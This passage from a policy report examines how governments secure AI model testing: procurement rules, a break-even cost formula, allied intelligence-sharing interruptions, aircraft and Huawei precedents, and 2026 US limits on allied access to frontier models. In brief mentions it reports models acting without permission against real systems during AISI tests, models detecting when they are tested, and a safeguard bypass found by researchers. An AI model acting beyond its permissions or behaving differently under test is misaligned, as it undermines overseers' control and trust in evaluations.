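All these methods deal with what a country needs, which a private company at home can often supply. American procurement policy also restricts what the government may outsource to contractors, even American ones. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The restriction mainly covers decisions that bind people or commit the government. Contractors can usually gather information and give advice.

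Under this rule, a contractor could test an AI model and recommend that the government restrict it, but only an official could order the restriction. In practice, a minister who cannot understand the test may simply do what the contractor recommends. To address this, the letter tells agencies to supervise contractors more closely when their work is "closely associated" with an official decision. It also identifies "critical functions", which an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. Contractors may help with these, but the agency has to keep enough skilled employees to understand what it needs, supervise the contractors' work and carry on if a contractor fails.

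The duty to keep skilled staff matters more for AI oversight than the ban on contracting out decisions. Few governments would let a testing company decide whether to ban a model, but far more are likely to buy a technical report that nobody on their staff can challenge.

The letter at first went only to civilian agencies by mistake, and a correction listed in Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012) clarified that it also covers defence. It still appears to be in force, though its future is less certain. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave the letter's definition in January 2026 and noted that the wording comes from an act of Congress, so the definition would survive if the letter were withdrawn. An administration could more easily change the letter's detailed instructions on keeping skilled staff. American agencies are also adopting rewritten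 procurement rules, including new rules on service contracts in the US Department of Energy's *PF 2026-11 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 37* (2025).

### Five questions to ask about a capability

The five questions below combine these methods and apply them to AI oversight. The combination is new, and no government has adopted it. The questions work best when asked about a specific task, such as testing models for cyber capabilities, because the answers for "evaluation" as a whole would be too mixed to be useful.

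1. Can the supplier refuse, or be ordered to? This is the concern behind Britain's operational independence. A good contract gives some protection against a company that changes its mind, but much less against an order from the company's own government.

2. Is rebuilding slower than the need arises? The American assessors ask about this under reconstitution time. British ministers warned businesses about Mythos eight days after its announcement, and they could not have hired testers in that time.

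3. Can the buyer check the result? A government that can repeat a sample of the tests, or at least spot a badly designed one, can safely leave much of the work to others. The American duty to keep skilled staff exists for this reason.

4. Does the work need secrets the state will not share? Britain keeps its cryptography at home partly to protect material that no other state may see. Some AI tests may draw on similar material, such as unpublished details of how a weapon works.

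5. Does it exercise public authority? Ordering a company to withdraw a model does, but measuring what the model can do does not.

The questions about secrets and public authority can determine whether a capability must be held at home, regardless of cost. Officials must do any work that exercises public authority. Work that needs secrets the state will not share with its allies must stay in the country, though domestic contractors with security clearance may be able to help.

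A government that cannot check the results of work it buys needs some expertise of its own, but not necessarily the whole capability. Five people who understand cyber testing well could supervise work that takes fifty people to do. They would need to do some testing themselves to keep their skills, so their budget should cover computers and access to models as well as salaries.

A government should consider together how likely a supplier is to refuse and how long a replacement would take to build. A capability that the state could replace in a week is hardly worth paying for every year, even if the supplier might withhold it. A long rebuilding time matters little if five independent suppliers in five countries offer the same service. The case for holding a capability at home is strong when a refusal is plausible and a replacement would take too long, but the government still has to ask whether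 the protection is worth the price.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule can help with that last step. It is also a synthesis and not official policy. A government should hold a capability if:

*yearly cost < expected days of interruption a year × harm per day × share of the harm that no fallback covers*

Suppose a testing institute costs £66 million a year, which is AISI's budget, and a government without one could expect to go 120 days a year without testing. If the government had no fallback, the institute would pay for itself once each day without testing caused £0.55 million of harm (£66 million divided by 120), which is less than a penny per person in Britain. If a private evaluator could prevent half of the harm, the threshold would double to £1.1 million a day.

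The 120 days are only illustrative, but the answer depends heavily on them. If an interruption of that length has a one in ten chance of happening each year, it amounts to 12 expected days a year. The table shows how much harm each day of interruption would have to cause for the £66 million to be worth spending, under different guesses.

| Expected days of interruption a year | Share no fallback covers | Break-even harm per day |
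|---|---|---|
| 120 | All | £0.55 million |
| 120 | Half | £1.1 million |
| 120 | A quarter | £2.2 million |
| 30 | All | £2.2 million |
| 30 | A quarter | £8.8 million |
| 12 | All | £5.5 million |
| 12 | A quarter | £22 million |

The highest threshold is forty times the lowest, and someone could reasonably defend any of these guesses. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm per day, which would be close to zero in a quiet month and could be very large in the week after the release of a model like Mythos. So the rule cannot settle a close case, and is more useful for showing what someone has to believe to support a proposal. A minister who thinks that interruptions will be rare and that allies will mostly fill the gap has to believe the harm would reach £22 million a day to justify spending £66 million a year on this ground alone.

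When a government fills in the numbers, the cost should be what it would spend to hold the capability, minus what it would otherwise pay somebody else. It should count only the days of interruption that holding the capability would prevent. The 17 days in autumn 2026 when AISI could not get new models therefore do not count in favour of employing testers, though they are a reason to seek firmer access to the models.

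Suppliers and their fallbacks also tend to fail together. A single order from Washington could stop both an American government institute and the American evaluator meant to replace it. The fallback would then cover almost none of the harm, even though the government had two suppliers. A British government would get more protection from a backup in Japan or France, even a somewhat less skilled one.

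The rule also treats every day of an interruption as equally harmful. A long interruption is probably worse than several short ones of the same total length, because officials can put up with old test results for a week but not for six months. The rule also leaves out the benefits a testing institute provides when nothing is interrupted, such as better advice to ministers and more influence with AI companies. Both omissions make the rule somewhat too strict about spending.

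### Lobbying, and the meaning of "sovereign"

Companies have an interest in getting their products onto a list of things that the country must make for itself. When Canada published its strategy, the defence industry association CADSI told its members in *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) that the government's strategy drew on years of their input, which the association had pressed on parliamentary committees, officials and the media. Britain's three 2025 lists together contain more than twenty different entries. Government bodies have interests too, so an AI institute is unlikely to conclude that a foreign institute could do its job.

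An entry that companies lobbied for may still be right, since they often know most about where a supply chain is weak. The lists can also shrink. Australia halved the number of its priorities in 2024, according to InnovationAus' *Govt focuses defence industry plan by halving priorities*, and kept to seven in 2026. But a shorter list can cover just as much if its headings are broader. In *SDIP26*, Harvey (2026), a retired Australian air marshal, argues that the 2026 strategy made the priorities more transparent but did not improve the framework for identifying and managing them.

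A better defence against lobbying is to make anyone who proposes an entry give reasons that others can check. An institute that wants £66 million would have to say how many days of interruption it expects, how much harm each day would do and why no ally could help. It could exaggerate all three, so the finance ministry or an outside panel should set the figures for harm. This would not stop the lobbying, but an inflated number is easier to challenge than a general appeal to national security.

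Another problem is that governments use the word "sovereign" to mean very different things. It can mean making everything at home, being free to use equipment without foreign permission, or simply preferring local companies. Canada's strategy uses at least two of these meanings. It calls for "sovereign control" over equipment bought abroad but also makes "Buy Canadian" its "guiding North Star", as BetaKit's *Feds’ $6.6-billion Defence Industrial Strategy* reported. Preferring local companies may be good economic policy, but it doesn't show what a government could do in a crisis.

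Official definitions are often narrower than the slogans. Britain has explicitly said that operational independence does not require making everything at home, and Australia's definition depends on whether it can use a capability when it chooses. For AI oversight, the practical test is whether anyone abroad could stop the work. An Australian company that tests American models over an American company's internet connection would satisfy a rule to buy Australian, but a US government order could stop its work overnight. AISI's Inspect software would fail the same rule because it is British, but nobody in Britain could stop an Australian institute from using its own copy.

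## What have allies learned from relying on each other's intelligence, weapons and safety tests?

National AI institutes are about three years old, so they offer little evidence of what happens when an ally withdraws its help. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and safety regulators have depended on foreign partners for decades, and some have lost that help at short notice.

### How the Five Eyes share intelligence

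The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of UKUSA, an agreement on signals intelligence (intercepted communications) that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, still called UKUSA the foundation of the two countries' cooperation in *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Most later rules are secret. The best public evidence of them is the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a partly redacted revision that the American and British agencies had informally agreed to by 1956.

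Under that text, each side supplies its intercepts, decoded messages and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". It can hold back a product only if the other side agrees. It can withhold a method on its own authority, but it has to describe the method well enough to convey its significance. Either side can end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

The two sides exchange raw intercepts as well as finished reports, so each can check the other's conclusions with its own analysts. Under the 1955 text, one-sided responsibility for major tasks was "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle, although popular accounts often give each member its own part of the world to cover. The agencies were instead to propose ways of reducing duplication. Even in wartime, when the agencies might divide tasks more broadly, each country stayed free to take on any task that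 its own interests required, so they could share the work without losing the ability to do it.

The alliance also depends on originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. Britain, for example, generally needed American consent to pass American intelligence to Australia. The rule makes countries more willing to share, but it also makes the alliance a weaker backup, because an ally may hold the report that a cut-off country needs and have no right to hand it over. AI companies can impose similar conditions by contract on the institutes that test their models.

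The text sets no minimum contribution. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to accept the security rules. They received the technical material that the American or British agency judged relevant to their tasks, so a member with more tasks could expect to receive more.

New Zealand shows how small an ally's contribution could be. A 1954 review found its only intercept station "of marginal value" (Filer, 2019, *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*). The reviewers recommended that nearly a third of the country's signals staff serve at Australian and British posts, where they would be more useful. By the early 1970s, ten of its radio operators were working at a British-Australian station in Singapore. New Zealand's agency, the GCSB, later accepted that it would never meet all its own needs and aimed to make a "meaningful contribution" to the common effort.

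### When the sharing stopped

On 4 February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the USS Buchanan, an American warship that might have been carrying nuclear weapons. Within days Washington cut visible intelligence and military ties, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. TIME's *A Rise in the Temperature* reported that the cuts included joint exercises, officer training and some intelligence sharing. In September 1986 the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, their defence treaty with Australia, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history.

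The NSA asked the other Five Eyes members to remove American content from what they gave New Zealand, according to sources that Filer cites. This use of originator control meant that Britain and Australia could not replace the lost intelligence by passing on American material. Some officials in Washington wanted to end all intelligence ties, but the NSA's director argued against damaging the five-nation arrangement. New Zealand stayed in the network and kept contributing. In 1985–86 its main station intercepted 165,174 messages, some from countries of little direct interest to New Zealand. The restrictions eased slowly. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, intelligence ties were fully restored in 2009, about 24 years after the dispute began.

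New Zealand responded to the American cuts in intelligence sharing by giving the GCSB more money and staff. In 1987 it decided to build a satellite interception station, partly to depend less on other countries. The station opened in September 1989, more than four years after the cuts, even though New Zealand already had an agency to run it. The GCSB still acknowledged that it could not replace American collection if it lost all of it. Its own work also gave no warning before French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, though nobody can say whether full American sharing would have done so.

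Ukraine's first interruption in American intelligence was much shorter. On 5 March 2025 Trump administration officials described a pause that could be brief, according to *Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025). Six days later the United States agreed to resume sharing intelligence after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire (Kakissis, Kelemen and Beardsley, 2025, *The US will resume Ukraine military aid and intelligence*). American HIMARS rocket launchers still worked, but a Ukrainian officer told the Daily Herald that target coordinates for them had stopped arriving "in recent weeks", so part of the interruption may have begun before the announcement.

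Washington also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government service that supplied satellite images from Maxar, a private American company. Ukraine kept its own drones and intercepts, and France said it was still supplying intelligence. It was never publicly clear exactly which American intelligence continued. When journalists asked whether Britain could act as a go-between, the prime minister's spokesman did not answer directly, according to The Spokesman-Review. Under originator control, Britain could have offered its own intelligence but would have needed American permission to pass on American material.

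The problem returned in October 2026, when American officials warned that they might suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian energy sites (CNN, cited in The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026). Ukrainian officials soon said that some of it had stopped (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026). President Zelensky said the interruption lasted three days, during which Ukraine received no American warnings of ballistic missiles (IANS, *US intelligence blackout hurt Ukraine*, 2026). By 18 October, he said the sharing was working again (Reuters, *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*, 2026).

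The American government disputed this account. President Trump had said that week that sharing continued, and the secretary of state denied any pause, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026). Lastovyria's *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (2026) found that people in Kyiv were nevertheless waking to explosions before any alert had sounded. Outsiders cannot settle every detail, but the dispute shows that a supplier can cut back without admitting it. A company could do the same to a testing institute by giving it a weaker version of a model or taking longer to answer its questions.

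Lastovyria also reports that Europe had no substitute for the American warnings. Ukraine and its European allies had 19 months after the first pause to find one and a strong reason to try, but missile-warning satellites take many years to build.

Dependent states sometimes withhold help too. For years Britain told an American-led task force in Florida about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean so that the US Coast Guard could stop and board them. American forces began destroying such boats in September 2025. Citing anonymous sources, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported that Britain had stopped supplying this intelligence more than a month earlier because officials considered the strikes illegal. The prime minister's office did not deny the pause, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean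 strikes*.

Neither government has said publicly how long the limits lasted. The limits covered one subject in one region, and other cooperation continued. British personnel served on American warships in the Caribbean during the strikes, according to defence ministry records described in *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes* (Overton, 2026). Canada chose a narrower limit. It kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to select boats for attack. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence agencies said they had also cut back on sharing intelligence, including on Russia, according to *Letter to Director Gabbard regarding intelligence sharing* (Himes and Castro, 2025).

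Britain avoided taking part in attacks it thought unlawful by withholding intelligence, but this did not stop the attacks. The Irish Times' *US military kills two people in attack on boat in Pacific* (2026) reported that American forces were still striking boats in August 2026. A smaller ally has some bargaining power if its partner values what it supplies, though usually less than the partner has.

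These interruptions lasted from three days to about 24 years, which makes it very hard to estimate the "expected days of interruption" in a break-even calculation. They arose from disputes over warships, peace talks and the law of war, so a good working relationship between the agencies could not have prevented them, though it probably did limit the damage to New Zealand. Allies are now reconsidering how much they rely on the United States, and the trend is towards autonomy, according to Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026). Britain's new armed forces minister faced the question in September 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Louise Sandher-Jones face à la dépendance du renseignement militaire britannique* (2026).

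### Dividing a dependence into parts

Britain makes only part of its nuclear force at home. It gets its Trident missiles from the United States under a 1963 sales agreement and draws them from a shared stock in the state of Georgia. It builds the submarines itself, and it designs and makes its own warheads, with some American components. The two countries exchange nuclear information under a separate 1958 treaty. Only the prime minister can authorise a British launch, and the government says it needs no American permission or satellite signal to carry one out.

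This lets Britain act alone in a crisis, but not maintain its nuclear force alone for decades. The Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry, estimated in 2014 that the force would probably last for months rather than years if the United States ended all cooperation. A government that claims an independent capability should therefore say how long that independence would last. An institute with its own staff and a downloaded model could keep working through a dispute of a few months, though its knowledge of the newest models would soon be out of date.

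Britain is much stricter about cryptography, which it keeps at home. Officials would know if a missile delivery didn't arrive and could start looking for an alternative, but a foreign supplier that had weakened a code could read British messages for years without anyone in London noticing.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, including some American allies, while American and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and rigged many of the machines.

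The comparison suggests that governments should worry most about failures they would not see. A government will know if an allied institute stops sending test results, but it may rely for a long time on a result that the ally's ministers have softened, or that comes from a badly designed test, unless its own staff notice the problem.

Allies may build their own version of a service they could lose, even before they lose it, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars.

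Fear of being denied access helps explain why European governments paid for something the Americans were giving away, though they also wanted contracts for their space companies and more accurate signals. Galileo offered its first services only in December 2016, so Europe relied on American assurances for many years while building it.

Britain helped pay for the Galileo satellite navigation system as a member of the EU, then lost access to its encrypted service for governments and armed forces when it left. Sharing a system with European allies had made Britain less dependent on the United States but more dependent on the EU. Ministers set aside £92 million to study a British system, which would have cost an estimated £3–5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020 after deciding it was not worth the price.

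### Relying on another country's safety regulator

Safety regulators offer a closer comparison with AI testing, because they often accept tests that others have done on foreign products. In aviation, the country where a company designs an aircraft normally certifies it, and other countries check it less thoroughly. An agreement in force since 2011 sets out how far the EU and the United States rely on each other's work. When the European regulator, EASA, approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, it relied largely on certification by the American regulator, the FAA.

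The FAA had in turn left much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees. An international panel that reviewed the certification later found that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked. This software, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots, contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Because European officials had relied on the FAA, both regulators' approvals depended heavily on what Boeing knew.

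The second crash was on 10 March 2019. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, when the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States did the same a few hours later.

The regulator with the best access to Boeing was thus among the last to ground the aircraft. It may have been protecting an American company, but it also said it was waiting for data linking the two crashes. Satellite tracking soon provided some. Other countries acted on weaker evidence. Most had no manufacturer of their own to consider, and China was also in a trade dispute with Washington. Whatever their motives, they could ground the aircraft without first working out exactly what was wrong with it.

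Deciding that the 737 MAX was safe again took far more expertise than grounding it. In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would do its own design review before lifting the ban. Its engineers looked beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight controls, and its pilots flew their own tests. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. EASA followed in January 2021, with some different conditions, including a procedure for silencing a false stall warning that might distract the crew. EASA could do this because it already employed people who certified Airbus aircraft. A small country's regulator could have grounded the aircraft but could hardly have repeated the review.

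Britain now relies on foreign regulators' assessments of many medicines. Since January 2024 its medicines agency, the MHRA, has run a faster procedure for products already approved in the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland or Singapore. It aims to decide the simpler cases in 60 days and the others in 110. The company must submit the foreign regulator's assessment, and the MHRA can still ask questions or refuse approval.

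The MHRA has kept its own scientists and its own system for monitoring side effects, which it would need if a foreign regulator missed something or Britain could not wait for a foreign decision. In December 2020, before this procedure existed, the MHRA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine ahead of both the United States and the EU. Relying on foreign regulators for routine approvals frees staff for urgent or unusual cases, provided that the government does not cut those staff to save money.

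### Testing Huawei's equipment with Huawei's money

Britain has also tested products from a country it did not trust. Huawei, a Chinese company, opened a centre in Oxfordshire in 2010 to examine the equipment it was selling to British telephone networks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearance. After a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement, the government set up an oversight board in 2014, chaired by a senior GCHQ official. Outside auditors checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

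Huawei's funding did not prevent harsh findings. In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks, and its 2019 report was worse. In one product the testers found 70 full copies of four versions of a common encryption library, which made it very hard to know whether engineers had fixed a flaw everywhere. The board blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them. The centre could find flaws but could not make Huawei correct them, and the board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before.

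A more basic problem was that, for much of the equipment, its testers could not prove that the Huawei source code they read was the code running in British networks. AI testers have the same problem when a company gives them one configuration of a model and sells another. Good access to the wrong version may be worse than limited access to the right one, because it makes people overconfident.

The arrangement lost much of its value because of a US decision. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in its new 5G networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's cyber agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for future Huawei products, since the company would have to redesign them around other parts. In July ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered companies to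 remove what they had by the end of 2027. The US decision had upset Britain's plans within two months, even though Britain had its own testers, legal powers and nearly ten years of experience with Huawei.

### Which lessons apply to frontier AI?

Aircraft and medicines regulators can accept each other's work because they largely agree on what counts as a good test and have legal arrangements for sharing information. Frontier AI has neither that agreement nor those arrangements, which weakens the comparison.

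| Product | Test methods | Duties between governments | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Settled in detail; a wing must carry one and a half times the greatest expected load | Treaties and bilateral agreements | Major design changes need approval |
| Medicines | Clinical trials to widely shared standards | Agreements on factory inspections; Britain chose on its own to recognise foreign approvals | Major changes need approval |
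| Huawei equipment | Code review and security testing, with no agreed pass mark | None; the centre depended on an arrangement with the vendor | Frequent software updates |
| Frontier AI | New and disputed; results change with the tools and computing power used | None that require governments to accept or share test results | The developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time |

Testers disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and some models can detect when they are being tested. If the United States approved a model, a British official would have to look at the tests behind the approval to know what it meant. Governments need common test methods before they agree to a treaty on mutual recognition, because otherwise they would be promising to accept results they cannot compare. Even with common methods, relying on another country's approval would carry risk, since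 the flawed 737 MAX passed through one of the most developed certification systems in the world.

Intelligence sharing is a better model for now, because it does not require partners to accept each other's conclusions. The UKUSA practice of exchanging raw material would suit AI testing well. Along with its report, an institute could send its allies the questions it asked, the model's answers and details of the test set-up. The allies could then check for mistakes with far fewer people than they would need to run the tests. The developer's confidentiality terms would have to allow this, so an institute should negotiate the right to share before it starts testing.

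The Five Eyes mostly collect intelligence about other countries, and each member can intercept some of it alone, whereas an American company that owns a closed model can refuse to let anyone test it. Cooperation is easier when the model comes from outside the alliance and anyone can download it. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, a week after its release, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The US government had no American company to protect in that case, so it is only weak evidence of how the two institutes would cooperate over an American model.

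The power to ground aircraft carries over to AI, at least in part. A government can tell its hospitals and ministries to stop using a model after a serious accident, and it needs much less evidence to do that than to certify the model as safe. It does need legal authority, a list of where the model is in use and someone who can judge whether the danger is real. It cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on may itself do harm. This power is therefore much more useful to a government that has planned what its services would use instead.

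Medicines recognition is a less useful precedent for now, because it depends on having several strong regulators. If one of Britain's partners became slow or unreliable, a drug company could use an approval from another. But few governments can test frontier models, and most of them need the cooperation of the same handful of American companies.

New Zealand's experience suggests that a small state does better if its partner would lose something by cutting it off. The NSA's director defended the five-nation arrangement in 1985, when other officials wanted to end it. New Zealand still received less intelligence for a long period, so an AI institute can try to earn similar support by finding flaws that companies and larger institutes have missed, but it would be unwise to rely on that support alone.

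## How dependable is access to models made in an allied country?

AI testers also had their access interrupted twice in 2026. In June the United States barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The US government reversed each decision within about three weeks, but AISI's technical skill did not shorten either interruption.

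### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

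The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tried could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order took Fable away from allies while anyone could still download a model able to produce the same exploit.

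In a second letter on 26 June, the commerce secretary exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back for a set of American organisations, but Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign partners.

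The first letter did not exempt allies. It appears to have covered even AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt the people who defend networks.

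Allies had little chance of preventing the order, because the dispute was between the US government and one American company, Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in February. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* mentions speculation that the government was singling the company out. Whether or not that is true, British or French diplomats could hardly have predicted the order from their own countries' relations with the United States.

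### Is using a model an export?

In June the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter for the first time to control access to a running AI model. The department uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

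Someone who uses a closed model over the internet never receives the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the position that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to restrict such access.

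The department can argue that access may leak some of the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from one to the other. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, and thinks that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use also depends on the claim that the model's safeguards cannot block them.

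The letter's scope is also hard to reconcile with the regulation it cited, which concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. An American customer with staff in Canada sued in June, but the court may never rule on the question now that the controls have ended. Even a strong legal case would have been little help to an ally, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court would probably have taken months.

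### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that only some American organisations could use the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (ITPro, 2026) reports that the company did not explain why it had left out AISI, and that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

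A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". This is compatible with AISI's earlier tests, since the Americans could have had access first each time. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model, while the Cabinet Office said it was still working closely with the company.

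The table shows what AISI missed. The entries for 22 September are based on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), and neither company confirmed them.

| Model | Release | Did AISI test it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
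| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and companies could again share models with AISI before release. The usual figure of 17 days for the gap in access is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when the first report appeared, so the gap for that model was at least 40 days. The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not require it.

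US officials gave no public reason for the reversal. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treated it as part of a softer line on AI safety, since two days earlier a new White House task force had told developers to report security incidents. President Trump had met the British prime minister in New York on 22 September, but no public evidence shows that British lobbying was decisive.

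AISI had no more opportunity to test Mythos 5.1 than a government with no testers, because hiring skilled staff does not secure access. Access is also of little use to a ministry that cannot test the model it is given. Skilled staff do make access more valuable when it returns, because they can prepare their tests on older models and start on the first day. But a good institute removes only part of a government's dependence, and securing access is mostly a matter of law and diplomacy.

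### The American case

The American position reflects security concerns as well as protectionism. If American agencies get a model that finds unknown software flaws a few weeks before others do, they can look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before anyone else learns of them. The more organisations hold a model with weakened safeguards, the more places the model, or the flaws it has found, could leak from. AISI's own record gives some grounds for caution, since models acted without permission against real systems during its tests.

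These arguments are strongest for Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards and never went on general sale. They are weaker for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, because anyone could look for weaknesses in those once they were on the market. Keeping AISI out before release mainly meant that fewer people had looked for faults by then. American and British hospitals also run much of the same software, so American hospitals can also repair the flaws that AISI finds in it.

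Giving American agencies early access to models was already official policy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The order also creates a clearinghouse for agencies to deal with software flaws, and it is explicitly not intended to create a licensing regime.

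The process has been less voluntary than the order suggests. Later in June, before any such framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a company that refused a request. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), by July the government was reportedly approving the lists of organisations that could use both companies' cybersecurity models, although the White House still called participation voluntary.

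When Anthropic restored Fable, it also promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models and to the safeguards, help from its technical staff during tests, and a large allocation of computing power. It made no similar promise to allied institutes in that announcement. If American agencies use their full 30 days and an ally has to wait until they finish, the ally gets the model on the day of its release. AISI can test before release only if the American review ends early, the two reviews overlap, or the company shares the model more than 30 days before release.

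### What might make access firmer

A government could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it in the country. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission part of this power, but Britain would need new legislation. The requirement would give companies a reason to plan for foreign tests and would prevent them from selling untested models in the country.

However, a British law that applied only to models sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Such a model could still matter a great deal to Britain if somebody stole it or if it found flaws in British systems. A company may also face contradictory orders. If the Commerce Department forbids it to send a model abroad and British law requires it to, the company will almost certainly obey the department and postpone its British launch, and AISI would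 still be unable to test the model.

Only an agreement with the producer state can deal with that conflict, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access. A useful guarantee would exempt named government testers from any future export order, limit how many days the United States could keep a model to itself before sharing it, and require notice before any suspension. A general promise of cooperation without such terms would help little. The exemptions of 26 June show that the Commerce Department can write rules for named partners and their foreign staff, but it took two weeks in the middle of a crisis. An exemption agreed in advance would have applied from the first evening.

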